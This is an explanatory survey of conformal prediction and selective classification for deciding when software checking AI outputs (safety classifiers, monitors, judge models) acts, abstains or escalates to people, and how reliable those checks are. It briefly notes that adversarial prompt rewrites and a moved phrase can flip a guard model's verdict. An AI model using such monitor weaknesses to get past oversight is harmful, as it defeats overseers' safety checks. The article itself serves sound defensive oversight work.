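# Conformal and Set-Valued Prediction for AI Oversight Decisions

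## What does a prediction set tell someone who oversees an AI system?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that attaches an error rate to a predictive model's output. It returns a prediction set, which contains every answer the method cannot rule out, rather than a single answer. The user chooses how often, on average, the set should contain the true answer. The method dates from the late 1990s and works with almost any model. Researchers have recently applied it to software that checks the behaviour of AI systems, often alongside selective classification, an older idea that lets the software withhold a verdict.

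In a typical case, a company runs a chatbot, and a second model reads each response before the user sees it. For one response, the second model returns a probability of 0.6 that the text is unsafe. The overseer, meaning the person or organisation responsible for the decision, must then allow the response, block it, or send it to a person for review. Conformal prediction replaces the 0.6 with one of four outputs: {safe}, {unsafe}, {safe, unsafe} or the empty set.

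### Where the scores come from

Several kinds of software produce scores like this one. One is a monitor, which scores an AI system's outputs or actions during use and can raise an alarm. In *C-SafeGen* (2026), for example, a guard model scores each claim while a language model is still writing. If the score passes a threshold, the system discards the claim and generates another.

A safety classifier labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) calls such classifiers guard models and distinguishes deciding whether a user's request is unsafe from deciding whether a response is unsafe given the request. Many monitors are safety classifiers running live, so the two terms overlap.

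A judge model is a language model that grades or compares other models' responses. Hu (2026) checked the labels in *Safety-Flag*, a content moderation benchmark, by having two judge models re-label 150 test items. Their labels agreed closely with the benchmark's. A reward model is trained on human preferences and gives each response a number, which developers use to train another model or to pick the best of several responses.

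The 0.6 usually comes from a language model's probabilities for its next word. For each item, Hu asked the model to choose between option A (flag) and option B (do not flag), took its probabilities for the two letters, and rescaled them to add up to one. Most dedicated guard models work similarly, predicting a one-word verdict from the whole conversation.

If the score were well calibrated, about 60 of every 100 responses with a score of 0.6 would be unsafe. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) illustrates calibration with weather forecasts. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70 to 80 percent on 50 different days, it should rain on about 38 of them. If it rains on only 20, the forecaster's percentages are unreliable.

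Safety classifiers often fail this test. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. For six older open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Hu found calibration errors from about 0.13 to 0.37, and all six were overconfident. The worst, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 85 percent of the benign items. Its calibration error was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on benign ones, so the reliability of its confidence depended on whether the item was harmful, which the overseer does not know.

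Dedicated guard models generally do better. Lek and colleagues report an error of 0.0875 for their own LLaDA-Guard, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. They also show that moving the phrase "credit card details" within a prompt can flip a conventional guard's verdict.

An overseer therefore cannot read a score of 0.6 as a 60 percent risk. But with some labelled cases, they can find out how this classifier's scores have related to the correct labels so far, which is all conformal prediction needs.

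### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Split conformal prediction, the commonly used version, is named for how it splits the data. One part trains the model, and a separate part sets a threshold. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure, and *SAFER* (2025), a method for filtering answers sampled from language models, presents it in the same form. For a safety classifier, the procedure works as follows.

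1. Collect n responses that played no part in training the classifier, and have people label each one safe or unsafe. This is the calibration set.
2. Give each calibration case a nonconformity score, which is large when the classifier did badly on that case. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label: s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x), where x is the response and y is the label.
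3. Choose a tolerable error rate α. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". This is the threshold, q̂.
4. For a new response, try each label in turn. A label enters the prediction set if s(x, y) ≤ q̂, which is the same as saying that the classifier gives it a probability of at least 1 − q̂.

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true label. The recipe makes it at least 1 − α.

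With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, consider the response with a 0.6 probability of being unsafe. The label "unsafe" has a score of 0.4 and the label "safe" has a score of 0.6. Both are below 0.70, so the prediction set is {safe, unsafe}. The classifier favors "unsafe", but in the calibration cases it gave the true label a probability of 0.4 or less too often for the method to exclude "safe" at a 10 percent error rate.

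For the same response and classifier, an overseer who tolerates more errors gets a smaller set. At α = 0.2, the threshold is the 80th smallest score. If that is 0.52, "safe" drops out and the set becomes {unsafe}. At α = 0.3, the threshold is the 70th smallest score. If that is 0.35, the set is empty.

| Prediction set | Labels at or below the threshold | Probability of "unsafe" when q̂ = 0.70 | Probability of "unsafe" when q̂ = 0.35 |
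|---|---|---|---|
| {safe} | "safe" only | below 0.30 | 0.35 or less |
| {unsafe} | "unsafe" only | above 0.70 | 0.65 or more |
| {safe, unsafe} | both | 0.30 to 0.70 | never |
| empty | neither | never | between 0.35 and 0.65 |

With this score, a set can contain both labels only if q̂ is at least 0.5 and can be empty only if q̂ is below 0.5, so the same threshold never produces both kinds of set. Which kind can occur depends on how the classifier's accuracy compares with the target. If the classifier gives more than half of its probability to the true label in at least 90 of the 99 calibration cases, the 90th smallest score is below 0.5, and the cases the classifier is least sure about get empty sets. The most accurate of Hu's six models was right on 86.4 percent of items, so at α = 0.1 a classifier like it would normally produce two-label sets and no empty ones. This doesn't establish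 whether either kind of set marks a response that is ambiguous in itself.

The method also works with more than two labels. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) applies a conformal method to a classifier with 14 labels for prompts, one for safe prompts and 13 for categories of risk. A set that contains three risk categories but not the safe label can leave no practical doubt that the prompt is unsafe, even though the kind of risk is uncertain.

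### Why the sets contain the true label as often as promised

The argument depends on one assumption, that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. This holds for independent draws from a single source and for random draws without replacement from a fixed pool, such as one week of logged responses.

If the new response's true label were known, the response would have a nonconformity score, just like the 99 calibration cases. Training finished before any of these 100 cases came in, so one fixed function scores them all, and the scores are exchangeable like the cases themselves. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) makes this step precise for data that are exchangeable as a whole, because shuffling only the calibration and new cases leaves the training data,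 and therefore the scoring function, unchanged.

If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, from smallest to largest. It is at or below the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a 90 in 100 chance. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when that label's score is at or below the threshold, so coverage is 90 percent. The overseer does not need to know the true label, because step 4 tries every label.

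Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) that coverage without ties equals ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉/(n+1) whenever ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉ ≤ n. This value is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1). Ties can only increase coverage.

The formula uses n + 1 because the new case counts as a member of the group. With 100 calibration cases, an ordinary 90th percentile would be the 90th smallest score, which would give coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1 percent, so the formula uses the 91st.

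When the calibration set is very small, the score needed to set the threshold may not exist. With eight cases at α = 0.1, for example, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores. By convention, the threshold is then infinite, so every prediction set contains both labels. These sets always include the true label but don't help the overseer identify it. The method needs at least 9 calibration cases before it can exclude any label at α = 0.1, and at least 99 at α = 0.01.

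Because the proof uses only ranks, stretching or squeezing the classifier's probabilities makes no difference. Hu used temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence with a single fitted number, and cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any predicted label or the ordering of items by confidence. With two labels, the same adjustment would leave every conformal prediction set unchanged, since the scores and the threshold move together. Temperature scaling brings a stated probability such as 0.6 closer to how often the model is right, but getting smaller sets at the same coverage requires a classifier that separates right labels from wrong ones more reliably.

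### Testing each label, and the origin of the method

Step 4 can also be read as a statistical test. To compute the conformal p-value for each candidate label, we count the calibration scores that are at least as large as that label's score, add one for the new case, and divide by n + 1. The p-value is small when the response would look unusual if that label were true. A label stays in the set when its p-value is greater than α.

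In the example above, suppose that 25 of the 99 calibration scores are 0.4 or more and that 14 are 0.6 or more. Then "unsafe" has a p-value of 26/100 and "safe" has one of 15/100. The prediction set contains both labels at α = 0.1, only "unsafe" at 0.2, and neither at 0.3, as before. An overseer who sees the two p-values can work out the prediction set for any error rate.

This is close to how the method began. In *Learning by Transduction*, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998) wanted a measure of confidence for the support vector machine, a classifier that gave a label but no usable estimate of how far to trust it. They fitted the machine once for each of the two possible labels, adding the new case to the training data with that label. The more unusual the data looked under one label, the more confidence they placed in the other. They also reported a quantity they called "possibility", which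 is low when the data look unusual under both labels, and a low value is a forerunner of the empty set.

In a small experiment, Gammerman and colleagues tested their new algorithm on telling handwritten 2s from 7s, with 800 training examples and 100 test examples. It made five errors and left one example undecided, while an ordinary support vector machine made one error. They therefore kept the ordinary machine's predictions and attached their own confidence measure to them. Split conformal prediction similarly uses the model to make predictions and a separate calculation to quantify their uncertainty.

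Refitting a large language model for every candidate label on every new case is infeasible. Split conformal prediction, which Harris Papadopoulos, Vovk and others introduced in 2002, fits the model only once, but it cannot also use the calibration cases for training.

### What the guarantee assumes, and what it averages over

The coverage guarantee requires no assumptions about the model. It holds even if the classifier is overconfident, badly trained or biased towards one label, but a bad classifier makes the prediction sets less informative. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with scores that are pure noise.

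When a method has 90 percent coverage, its one-label sets can still be right less than 90 percent of the time. Suppose the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", and their scores are independent random numbers. At α = 0.1, each label would enter the set about 90 percent of the time, whether or not it was correct. About 81 percent of the sets would hold both labels, 1 percent would be empty, and 18 percent would hold one label, which would be wrong half the time. Coverage would still be 90 percent. An overseer who plans to act automatically on one-label sets and abstain on the rest therefore needs a guarantee about the error rate among one-label sets.

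The guarantee assumes that the data are exchangeable, but last month's ordinary traffic is not exchangeable with prompts from people trying to get past the classifier. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, the classifier's accuracy fell from 79 percent on plain prompts to 59 percent on adversarial rewrites. Calibration on plain prompts alone cannot guarantee coverage after a change like that.

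Coverage refers to the label that the people who built the calibration set would have given, so their labelling policy and mistakes carry over into the prediction sets. Bellotti and Zhao add that the software must have no bugs, and they recommend measuring coverage on real labelled cases even though the theory guarantees it.

The coverage guarantee is an average over cases. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine two groups that make up 90 and 10 percent of a population. If the prediction sets always contain the true label in the large group and never in the small one, coverage is still exactly 90 percent. The small group may well be the one that matters to an overseer.

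The coverage guarantee also averages over the calibration sets an overseer might have drawn, but in practice the overseer will draw one and keep its threshold for weeks or months. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the cases are independent (a stronger condition than exchangeability) and the scores have no ties, coverage for a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, its mean is 90 percent and its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. The overseer's threshold therefore has roughly a 46 percent chance of giving less than 90 percent coverage for as long as it stays in use.

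A larger calibration set narrows the spread in coverage. With 1,000 cases, coverage typically lands between 88 and 92 percent, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 for most purposes. An overseer who has only 99 labelled cases can raise the threshold instead. To keep the chance of coverage falling below 90 percent under one in ten, the overseer has to move the threshold from the 90th smallest score to the 94th, and more sets will then contain both labels.

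## How does a system decide when to abstain, and what can be guaranteed?

Suppose an overseer runs a safety classifier with 90 percent coverage on 1,000 responses. The prediction set is {safe, unsafe} for 400 of them, which people review, and a single label for the other 600, which software acts on automatically. About 100 of the 1,000 sets miss the true label. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so all of these misses fall among the 600 automatic decisions, and about 16.7 percent of those decisions are wrong.

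Lowering α gives the overseer only indirect control over the error rate of the automatic decisions. At α = 0.06 there would be 60 errors, or 10 percent of 600 automatic decisions. But a lower α also turns some one-label sets into two-label sets, so there would be fewer than 600 automatic decisions and the error rate would be above 10 percent. In selective classification, the overseer sets a target for this error rate directly.

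### A confidence score and a threshold

Selective classification is older than conformal prediction. In the 1950s, C. K. Chow studied character-recognition machines that could reject a character instead of guessing. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rejection rule, which is to reject a case if the probability of its most probable label is below a threshold. The paper also described how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other.

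The confidence threshold for abstaining depends on the costs of an error and a human review. If the top label is right with probability p, acting on it has an average cost of (1 − p) × (cost of an error). Acting costs no more than asking a person when p ≥ 1 − (cost of a review)/(cost of an error). *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) assumes that sending a support ticket to the wrong team costs five times as much as having a person sort it, which gives a threshold of 0.80.

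Chow assumed that the true probabilities are known, but a classifier's estimates of them are often wrong. Gupta therefore tried several thresholds on calibration data for a simple trained classifier. A threshold of 0.60, rather than 0.80, gave the lowest loss. On new tickets, it reduced wrong routes from 15.3 to 3.5 percent.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the definitions that later work uses. A selective classifier is a pair of functions: f gives a label, and g equals 1 if the system acts on that label and 0 if it abstains. With a loss ℓ that is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the two quantities of interest are:

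- acceptance rate: Φ = E[g(X)]
- selective risk: R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / Φ

They call the acceptance rate "coverage", which is a different quantity from the coverage of a prediction set. An error can be any mismatch the overseer cares about, such as a judge model disagreeing with a human grader.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also showed that a system can avoid all errors by abstaining if there are finitely many candidate rules and one of them is exactly right. The system acts only where every rule that fits the training data gives the same label. With infinitely many candidates, even just linear boundaries, there are data on which such a system must abstain on every case. Safety labels come from people who disagree and make mistakes, so no candidate rule is exactly right and a realistic target allows some errors.

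*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applies the idea to already trained neural networks. The confidence score is the highest probability the network gives to any label, and the system acts when the score reaches a threshold θ. The score only needs to rank cases sensibly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network was wrong on about 6.5 percent of all images. With a target error rate of 1 percent, the system accepted 78.6 percent of new images and was wrong on 0.92 percent of those. On ImageNet, which has far more classes, it accepted only 26 percent of images with a 2 percent target and 65 percent with a 10 percent target.

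### Selective risk against acceptance rate

Moving the threshold from strict to lax traces a curve of selective risk against acceptance rate. The area under this curve (AURC) is the average selective risk across all acceptance rates, and lower is better.

If a classifier gets one of five cases wrong, its average selective risk depends on how confident it was in that case. When cases are accepted one by one from most to least confident and the wrong one comes last, the selective risks are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 20 percent, which average 4 percent. If the wrong one comes first, the risks are 100, 50, 33, 25 and 20 percent, which average about 46 percent, even though the classifier's accuracy is the same.

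A score that doesn't rank cases gives a flat curve. When Gupta prompted GPT-4o-mini, an older model, with examples of each category, the model reported a confidence of 1.000 for every ticket and was right on 45.9 percent of them. Its AURC was 0.541, the same as its overall error rate. Recalibration changed the confidence to 0.480 for every ticket. That is closer to the model's actual accuracy, but no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones when they all have the same score.

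An overseer choosing between two systems learns more from their selective risks at the same acceptance rate than from their AURCs, because AURC includes acceptance rates that nobody would use. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give an example of how comparing systems at different acceptance rates can mislead. One model answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of those right, and another answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent right. But the second might also reach 99 percent if it answered only the 5 percent it was most confident about.

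### Conformal risk control: a guarantee on average

A curve drawn from calibration data is an estimate, so an overseer who picks the laxest threshold that meets the target on that curve is likely to pick one that, by chance, did better on the calibration data than it will on new cases. Statisticians offer two kinds of protection against this, which differ in what they average over.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended split conformal prediction from missed labels to other losses. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration case i at setting λ, where a larger λ is more cautious, and let B be the largest possible loss. The method takes the smallest λ for which

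(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next case, E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)], is guaranteed to be at most α. As with coverage, the expectation is over both the new case and the calibration set.

For example, an overseer with 100 responses known to be unsafe may want a monitor to miss at most 5 percent of such responses. The loss is 1 for a miss, so B = 1, and the condition is (misses + 1)/101 ≤ 0.05. The overseer may therefore use a threshold at which the monitor misses at most four of the 100.

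In the formula, B is the largest possible loss and stands in for the unknown loss on the new case. If the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α with B, it is also at most α with the real loss. Under exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. λ̂ is at least as cautious as the setting someone who knew the new label would choose, so the guarantee holds as long as extra caution never increases the loss.

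Selective risk does not meet that condition. If the software acts on ten cases and gets one wrong, selective risk is 10 percent. A stricter threshold that drops one of the correct cases raises it to one in nine, or 11 percent. Conformal risk control does apply to the share of all cases that the software both accepts and gets wrong, because that share never increases as the threshold rises. But selective risk can be higher than that share. If the software accepts 50 percent of cases, and the ones it gets wrong make up 5 percent of all cases, selective risk is 10 percent. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) treats controlling the total harm from the cases a system acts on and controlling the harm per such case as separate goals.

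The gap in the proof matters because the rule can miss its target. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 12 percent of cases at every confidence level, and the target is 10 percent. In some calibration sets, the most confident cases happen to contain few errors, so a rule that picks the laxest threshold meeting the target will find one, even though the true selective risk is 12 percent at every threshold. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample to a published rule of this type, and *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) also concludes that the standard theorem does not carry over.

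Two repairs appeared in 2026. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proved that the simple rule keeps selective risk below

α + 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1),

where K is the largest number of places in the confidence ranking that the threshold moves when one case leaves the data. With 999 calibration cases, α = 0.1 and an average K of 5, the bound is 10.9 percent. K tends to be small if the confidence score ranks cases well, but the overseer has to estimate it, and Wang and colleagues point out that the proposed estimate has no general finite-sample guarantee.

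Wang and colleagues instead start from a threshold whose selective risk is below the target by a known margin, and they limit how far the rule may loosen it. If that threshold accepts half of all cases, with a 4 percent error rate among them, and the target is 10 percent, their formula lets the rule accept at most 33 more cases in a calibration set of 1,000. That would raise the acceptance rate only from about 50 to 53 percent. The overseer also needs separate data to establish the margin.

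### An upper bound for the threshold in use

These guarantees, like the coverage guarantee, average over calibration sets. The second kind of guarantee applies to the one threshold the overseer will keep using: P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ. Here δ is the maximum chance of drawing a calibration set so misleading that the true selective risk R(λ̂) exceeds the target α.

For a single threshold, fixed in advance, the binomial distribution is enough. Suppose the threshold accepts m calibration cases and k of them are wrong. If the cases are independent and the true selective risk is R, then k follows a binomial distribution with m trials and error probability R. The upper bound b is the error rate at which seeing k or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ:

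Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(m, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ.

The true selective risk exceeds b with probability at most δ. If there are no errors, only the term j = 0 remains, so (1 − b)ᵐ = δ and b = 1 − δ^(1/m). With 300 accepted cases, no errors and δ = 0.05, b is 0.99 percent. Three errors would raise it to about 2.6 percent. An overseer needs about 3,000 accepted cases with no errors to get the bound down to 0.1 percent.

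Only accepted cases count towards m. At an acceptance rate of 50 percent, 300 accepted cases take about 600 labelled ones.

In practice nobody knows the right threshold in advance, and each extra threshold tested is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv search by repeated halving and divide δ by the number of steps, which is 13 for 5,000 cases. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes fixed-sequence testing, which avoids the division. The overseer lists the thresholds from strict to lax before seeing the calibration labels, tests each one at the full δ, stops at the first failure, and uses the last threshold that passed.

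Here is an invented example with a 5 percent target and δ = 0.05:

| Confidence threshold | Accepted cases | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% | pass |
| 0.95 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 3.8% | pass |
| 0.90 | 300 | 8 | 2.7% | 4.8% | pass |
| 0.85 | 400 | 16 | 4.0% | 6.0% | fail, stop |

The overseer uses 0.90. At 0.85 the observed error rate was also under 5 percent, but 400 cases are too few to rule out a true rate above 5 percent.

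Testing each threshold at the full δ is safe because the scan stops at the first failed test. The procedure can approve a threshold whose true selective risk is above the target only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. This argument doesn't require selective risk to fall steadily as the threshold rises, so it applies in some cases where conformal risk control does not.

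A scan that starts with too strict a threshold can end without finding one that passes. Fifty accepted cases without an error give an upper bound of 5.8 percent on the error rate, which fails a 5 percent target, so the scan stops before the overseer can test laxer thresholds that might have passed. In this example, the first threshold should accept at least 59 cases.

An overseer also can't tell from the bound how much work will be left for people. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) offers a combined guarantee on selective risk, the acceptance rate and whether the benefits of abstaining outweigh its drawbacks.

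### How often language model outputs pass

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested how well such guarantees work in practice. Despite the title, the paper uses the high-probability guarantee, with δ = 0.1 and thresholds scanned from strict to lax. It tested six older open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets, with tasks such as answering factual questions and extracting names or fields from text. Combining these with up to six confidence scores and four error targets between 5 and 20 percent gave 716 configurations.

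Kotte compared three upper bounds, all of which also work for losses between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's bound adds a margin that depends only on the number of accepted cases. The empirical Bernstein bound adds a smaller margin when the losses vary little. The betting test uses a running total that grows whenever a case's loss is below the target, and the threshold passes once the total reaches 1/δ, or 10 here. The middle column follows from Kotte's formulas.

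| Bound | Accepted cases needed at a 10% target if none is wrong | Configurations certified |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 150 | 51 (7.1%) |
| Empirical Bernstein | 71 | 72 (10.1%) |
| Betting | at least 49 | 80 (11.2%) |

The certificates issued were reliable. In the main run, no certified configuration exceeded its target on the test data. Over five random splits, one of the 409 configurations that the betting test certified did. But most certificates went to configurations that least needed the guarantee. The betting test certified 72 of the 88 configurations in which the loss varied little, and 8 of the other 628. On the easiest dataset, JSON extraction, the models' average error was only 3 percent before any abstention.

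A high base error makes certification harder for any method. Let μ be the error rate with no abstention and p the acceptance rate. Accepted cases contribute at most αp to the total error, and rejected cases at most 1 − p, even if every one of them was wrong. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which means that the system must abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all cases. The best of the older models in Hu's moderation test, which was wrong on 13.6 percent of items, would have to abstain on at least 9 percent to meet a 5 percent target. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, the models in Kotte's study were wrong 80 percent of the time. A 20 percent target then requires abstaining on at least 75 percent of questions, and no configuration on that dataset passed.

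Kotte attributes the NQ-Open result to this minimum, but it can't be the whole explanation. Even a quarter of the calibration questions would be more than 500 cases, plenty for any of the three bounds. The minimum also assumes a score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but the best score on NQ-Open, which measures how often repeated samples agree, ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 80 percent of the time.

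The test procedure may account for some failures too. Kotte's scan can start at a threshold that accepts only 20 cases. Hoeffding's margin is then 27 percentage points, which is larger than any of the four targets, so the scan stops immediately even if all 20 answers are right. When each answer is scored only as right or wrong, the exact binomial bound needs only 22 error-free cases at a 10 percent target. The low totals result partly from cautious bounds, and an overseer with a more accurate model and a better starting point should expect to do better.

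### Training a model to abstain

In the methods described so far, the decision to abstain comes from a threshold outside the model. Developers can also train a language model to say that it doesn't know. In TruthRL, one such method, the model receives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error.

Zhang and colleagues compared three methods that train a model to abstain with thresholds on the original model's confidence, at the same acceptance rate. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. Thresholding on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ, gave a lower average selective risk than R-Tuning (23.6 percent against 29.0) and UCPO (24.6 against 32.0). TruthRL did better than thresholding, with 26.9 percent against 31.3.

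To find out why, they split selective risk at acceptance rate c into parts:

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis.

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate, G_ans is the net gain from giving better answers, and G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. If r₀ is 30 percent and the model answers 80 percent of questions, selective risk is 22.7 percent when G_dis is 59 percent and 16.5 percent when G_dis is 84 percent.

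Those two shares are close to what Zhang and colleagues measured. A plain probability score reached 59.5 percent, semantic entropy 84.6 percent, and TruthRL 84.3 percent. So TruthRL was no better than a good outside score at choosing what to withhold. Its advantage came from answering better, which added about 5 percentage points.

This suggested training the model only for accuracy and then applying a threshold. When the confidence score came from a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations, this approach's average selective risk was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's. The lead came entirely from one model, Qwen3-8B, and TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two. The stronger argument for a threshold is therefore control over the acceptance rate, rather than lower risk. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining moved its acceptance rate by less than 5 percentage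 points in eight of nine settings. An overseer can calculate a binomial bound for such a model, but has no threshold to tighten if the bound is above the target.

A system can also apply a threshold outside the model before an answer is complete. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to estimate, after each token, the probability that the final answer will be correct. Generation stops when the estimate falls below the value assigned to abstaining, which is Chow's rule applied at every step. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, a Qwen2.5 model was right 43 percent of the time without abstention. When it abstained on 90 percent of problems, it was right on 91 percent of the rest, compared with 75 percent for the best alternative. These accuracies were measured and have no certified bound. At that abstention rate, an overseer would have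 to label about 3,000 problems to collect 300 accepted answers.

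## Does an average guarantee protect against rare, dangerous cases?

A safety classifier can have 90 percent coverage and still miss every unsafe response. If 100 of 10,000 responses are unsafe, 90 percent coverage allows about 1,000 prediction sets to omit the true label, and these could include the sets for all 100 unsafe responses. A classifier that always returned {safe} would have 99 percent coverage on the same responses.

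Statisticians call this average over all cases marginal coverage. An overseer could require a higher level. At 99.95 percent, about five of the 10,000 sets would miss the true label, so even if all five belonged to unsafe responses, the sets for the other 95 unsafe responses would be right. But the threshold would have to be so high that many ordinary responses would get both labels and go to a reviewer.

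### A threshold from the unsafe cases alone

Label-conditional coverage applies the guarantee to each true label separately:

P(true label is in the set | true label is y) ≥ 1 − α, for every label y.

Class-conditional conformal prediction changes one step of split conformal prediction. To decide whether to include "unsafe" in the set, the overseer compares that label's score only with the scores of unsafe calibration cases. It decides whether to include "safe" in the same way, using only the safe cases. The proof barely changes, because a new unsafe response is exchangeable with the unsafe responses in the calibration set.

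Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, compared a single threshold with separate thresholds for spam and legitimate email, using 999 calibration messages and a target error rate of 5 percent. With a single threshold, the prediction sets missed the true label for 9.06 percent of spam and 3.64 percent of legitimate email, averaged over eight runs. With separate thresholds, the figures were 5.15 and 5.10 percent. Spam made up roughly two fifths of those messages, so a label doesn't have to be rare to get worse coverage than the average.

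The overseer can also choose a different α for each label. If the system raises an alarm whenever the set contains "unsafe", the α for that label limits the share of unsafe cases it misses, but a lower α generally means more false alarms. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) calibrated a model that predicts whether a robot's grip on an object will fail. Allowing 5 percent of failures to go unflagged led to false alarms on 11 percent of good grips. Allowing 10 percent reduced the false alarms to 4 percent.

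At those rates, an overseer checking 10,000 responses, 100 of them unsafe, would catch 90 unsafe responses with 396 false alarms, or 95 with 1,089. Catching the extra five adds 693 false alarms. Calibration only picks a point on this trade-off, and improving the trade-off requires a score that better separates safe from unsafe responses.

### How many unsafe examples are enough?

The minimum calibration set size, n ≥ 1/α − 1, now applies to the unsafe cases alone. At α = 0.05, the overseer needs at least 19 of them. With 19, the alarm threshold is the lowest probability of "unsafe" that the classifier gave to any of them. A new unsafe case has a 1 in 20 chance of getting a lower probability and going unflagged.

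That 5 percent is an average over calibration sets. To find out how often a particular threshold is worse, consider the score below which exactly 5 percent of all unsafe cases fall. The threshold misses more than 5 percent only if all n calibration cases are above this point, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. With 19 cases, that is 38 percent. To bring it down to δ, the overseer needs

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α),

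which is 59 cases when α and δ are both 0.05.

| Tolerated missed detection rate | Unsafe cases needed for the average guarantee | Unsafe cases needed for 95% confidence | Random cases to label to find that many, if 1% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | about 5,900 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | about 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | about 299,500 |

These are minimums, and they give a fragile threshold because one mislabelled or very odd case can lower it and multiply the false alarms. The overseer needs 93 calibration cases instead of 59 to allow for one miss among them and still have 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most 5 percent.

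The last column assumes that the overseer labels random traffic. The overseer can instead search for unsafe cases, since the threshold for "unsafe" doesn't depend on how many safe cases are in the calibration set. The unsafe cases found this way must still be like those that will arise in use.

### Warning systems for cars, robots and aircraft

Robotics engineers worked with such small numbers of unsafe examples before the method was applied to language models. Luo and colleagues built a driver alert from software that forecasts the paths of nearby traffic, using the predicted distance to other road users as the score. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples from one driving dataset, the missed detection rate stayed within its bound, and the false alarm rate was well below 1 percent. They suggest using somewhat more unsafe examples than the minimum, about 30 for a 5 percent target.

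The paper contrasts this with a high-probability guarantee, which would take about 600 unsafe examples at α = δ = 0.05 by its formula. But that formula uses Hoeffding's bound, and the exact calculation above needs only 59. An overseer can therefore get the stronger guarantee with about a tenth of the examples the comparison suggests.

Luo and colleagues also point out that missed detections can cluster. Clustering hardly matters to a driver who will face at most one collision, but it matters to a company with a large fleet. The overseer of a widely used chatbot is more like the company, because a prompt that gets past the threshold once can be copied thousands of times.

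*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert designed to warn test pilots 0.25 seconds before an aircraft exceeds a safe limit. A simple model predicts the aircraft's state that far ahead, and the score compares the predicted state's distance to the nearest unsafe example with its distance to the nearest safe one. Over ten repetitions, each with 50 unsafe simulated runs for calibration and 500 runs for testing, the average miss rate stayed within the bound. A score based directly on predicted lateral acceleration, the quantity that defined "unsafe" in this test, gave fewer false alarms, but overseers of AI systems rarely have such a direct measure of harm. The study was a proof of concept, tested only in simulation.

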